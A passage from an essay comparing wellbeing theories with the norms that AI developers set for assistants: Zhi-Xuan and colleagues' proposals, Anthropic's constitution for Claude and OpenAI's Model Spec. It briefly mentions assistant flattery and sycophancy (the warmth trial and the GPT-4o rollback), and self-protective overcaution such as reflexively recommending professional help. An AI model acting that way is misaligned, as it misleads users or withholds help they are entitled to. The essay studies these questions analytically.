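They think developers already train models on norms more than the developers realise. A rater who judges whether a reply is harmless, or how well it follows instructions, is applying a standard. Similarly, a dog show judge picks the best poodle, which may not be the dog the judge would like to take home. On this view, raters' choices help a model learn what a good reply is, but provide little evidence of what the raters want for themselves.

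Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several norms for a general-purpose assistant. It should admit that it may not know what its user wants. It should put the user's values ahead of passing requests, and let those values change without manipulating them. It should avoid harming other people. When a choice is hard, it should help the user understand the choice without pretending to know which option is best.

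This last norm casts doubt on the bakery calculation, which gave every outcome a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some options may not be comparable in this way. Philosophers often test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose the user can't say whether the office or the bakery would be better. If the two were equal, an extra £100 a year at the office should make it the better choice. Most people would still be undecided, which suggests that neither option is better and that they aren't equal.

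An assistant that accepted this would describe how the two lives differ and leave out its own opinion. Mill allowed more than this, since he thought people could argue hard against a choice they believed was a mistake. Leaving out the opinion makes sense if the options can't be compared. But if the user is undecided only because they haven't asked about the lease, the assistant should help them find out.

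Some roles have norms that don't depend on any theory of wellbeing. A librarian finds the book a reader asks for and keeps their borrowing private, without deciding whether the book will be good for them. A doctor's role involves a particular good, health, and a teacher's involves learning. An assistant that only repaired spreadsheets could follow norms like the librarian's.

A general-purpose assistant comforts lonely users and discusses with others whether to quit their jobs, so its role covers more than one good. Its norms have to refer to the user's interests as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose norms of this kind, under which the assistant should promote its user's interests and values within limits that protect others. Applying these norms requires some idea of what the user's interests are.

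Like Gabriel and Keeling's proposed rule, these norms can settle some cases without a theory of wellbeing, but they don't determine how warm the assistant should be with the lonely user. They also permit only "normatively acceptable" changes in values. To apply this to the user who drifted from writing into reading the daily chapters, a developer has to decide whether that change was acceptable, and the theories provide different tests for that.

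A defender could reply with Gabriel's point that people can share a norm for different reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in AI to negotiate the norms, and don't claim to know what the final list should be. Negotiation should work best where people already have relevant experience. Few people have had a companion that is available all night and never gets tired, so they would probably have to argue about whether such a companion is good for someone before they could agree on norms for it.

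### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic issued *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train Claude. The document is partly an attempt to write such norms down. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what users want right now, their deeper goals, the standards they haven't mentioned, their autonomy and their wellbeing. Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic or dishonest.

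Anthropic doesn't name a theory of wellbeing in these passages, but the instructions draw on all three.

| What Anthropic asks for | Theory it resembles |
|---|---|
| Interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally | actual desires |
| Accept reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection" | informed desires |
| Encourage genuine connection and support people's growth | objective list |
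| Have people leave a conversation feeling better off | hedonism |
| Respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives | an objective list that includes autonomy, or a limit on paternalism under any theory |

The test for reliance works well in the novelist's case. Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should treat the request differently if the person has said they want to improve. So Claude could write a chapter for someone who just wants something to read, but should hesitate with someone who has said they want to become a novelist.

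If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is close to the policy of encouragement, which was the easiest of the three policies to defend for the lonely user.

The contented sixty-year-old is a harder case because the instructions conflict. Claude has reason to drop the subject of friends, since this user has thought about their reliance on the assistant and endorsed it. But Claude should also encourage connection, which is a reason to raise the subject again.

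To avoid imposing its own idea of the good, Anthropic asks Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be a good presence in someone's life. People widely agree that flattery is bad for us and that moralising is disrespectful. They agree less about solitude. Several religions have honoured hermits, but many people would encourage a hermit to spend time with others.

Anthropic leaves such conflicts mostly to Claude's judgement. It argues that fixed rules can't anticipate every situation and may teach Claude the wrong lesson. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Two people like the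 sixty-year-old could therefore get different treatment.

Users also reach Claude through other companies' products. Those companies can restrict it, for example by telling it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, and Claude should generally comply. But they may not turn it against users' basic interests. By default, Claude must still tell users what it can't help with and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

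The assistant must also avoid deceiving users in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to, so it can't lie to the eighty-five-year-old, whichever theory of wellbeing is true.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published its comparable document, the Model Spec, in May 2024. According to *Positive Alignment*, the Model Spec sets out a hierarchy for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. This hierarchy isn't a theory of wellbeing. If a user asks for flattery and neither OpenAI nor the developer has forbidden it, the hierarchy doesn't determine whether flattery is good for the user.

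In December 2025 OpenAI added directives about the assistant's character, including "love humanity, be curious, be warm". Loving someone involves wanting things to go well for them, so a developer who takes the directive seriously still needs an idea of what going well means. Developers also need to be careful with warmth, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the adjustment that made a model warmer also made it more sycophantic.

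After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That sounds closer to desire theory, though it depends on how the company measures satisfaction.

Both companies have also consulted the public. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their views differed from its policy. It rejected some of their proposals, including erotica and customised political content, as too risky. Anthropic worked with a research organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, which recruited a thousand people to draft principles for a model. A model trained on these principles showed less bias and did equally well on standard tests.

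Consultation gives the public some say in rules that affect them. People can approve the same principle but understand it differently, so the companies would learn more by asking them what an assistant should do for the contented sixty-year-old.

### Checking the rules against behaviour

A company can publish a good rule and still train a model that breaks it. When Anthropic released the constitution, it warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. The studies of Claude by Sturgeon and Sharma and their colleagues can't show whether the new text improved Claude's behavior, because the studies used models or conversations from before 2026.

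A developer could test this by simulating the conversation with the sixty-year-old several hundred times, before and after training on the constitution. The developer would count how often Claude brought up friends again after the user had thought about it and declined, and how often it never mentioned them to a lonely user. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to repeat wellbeing tests after each major update and check whether their models have become more agreeable or more withholding.
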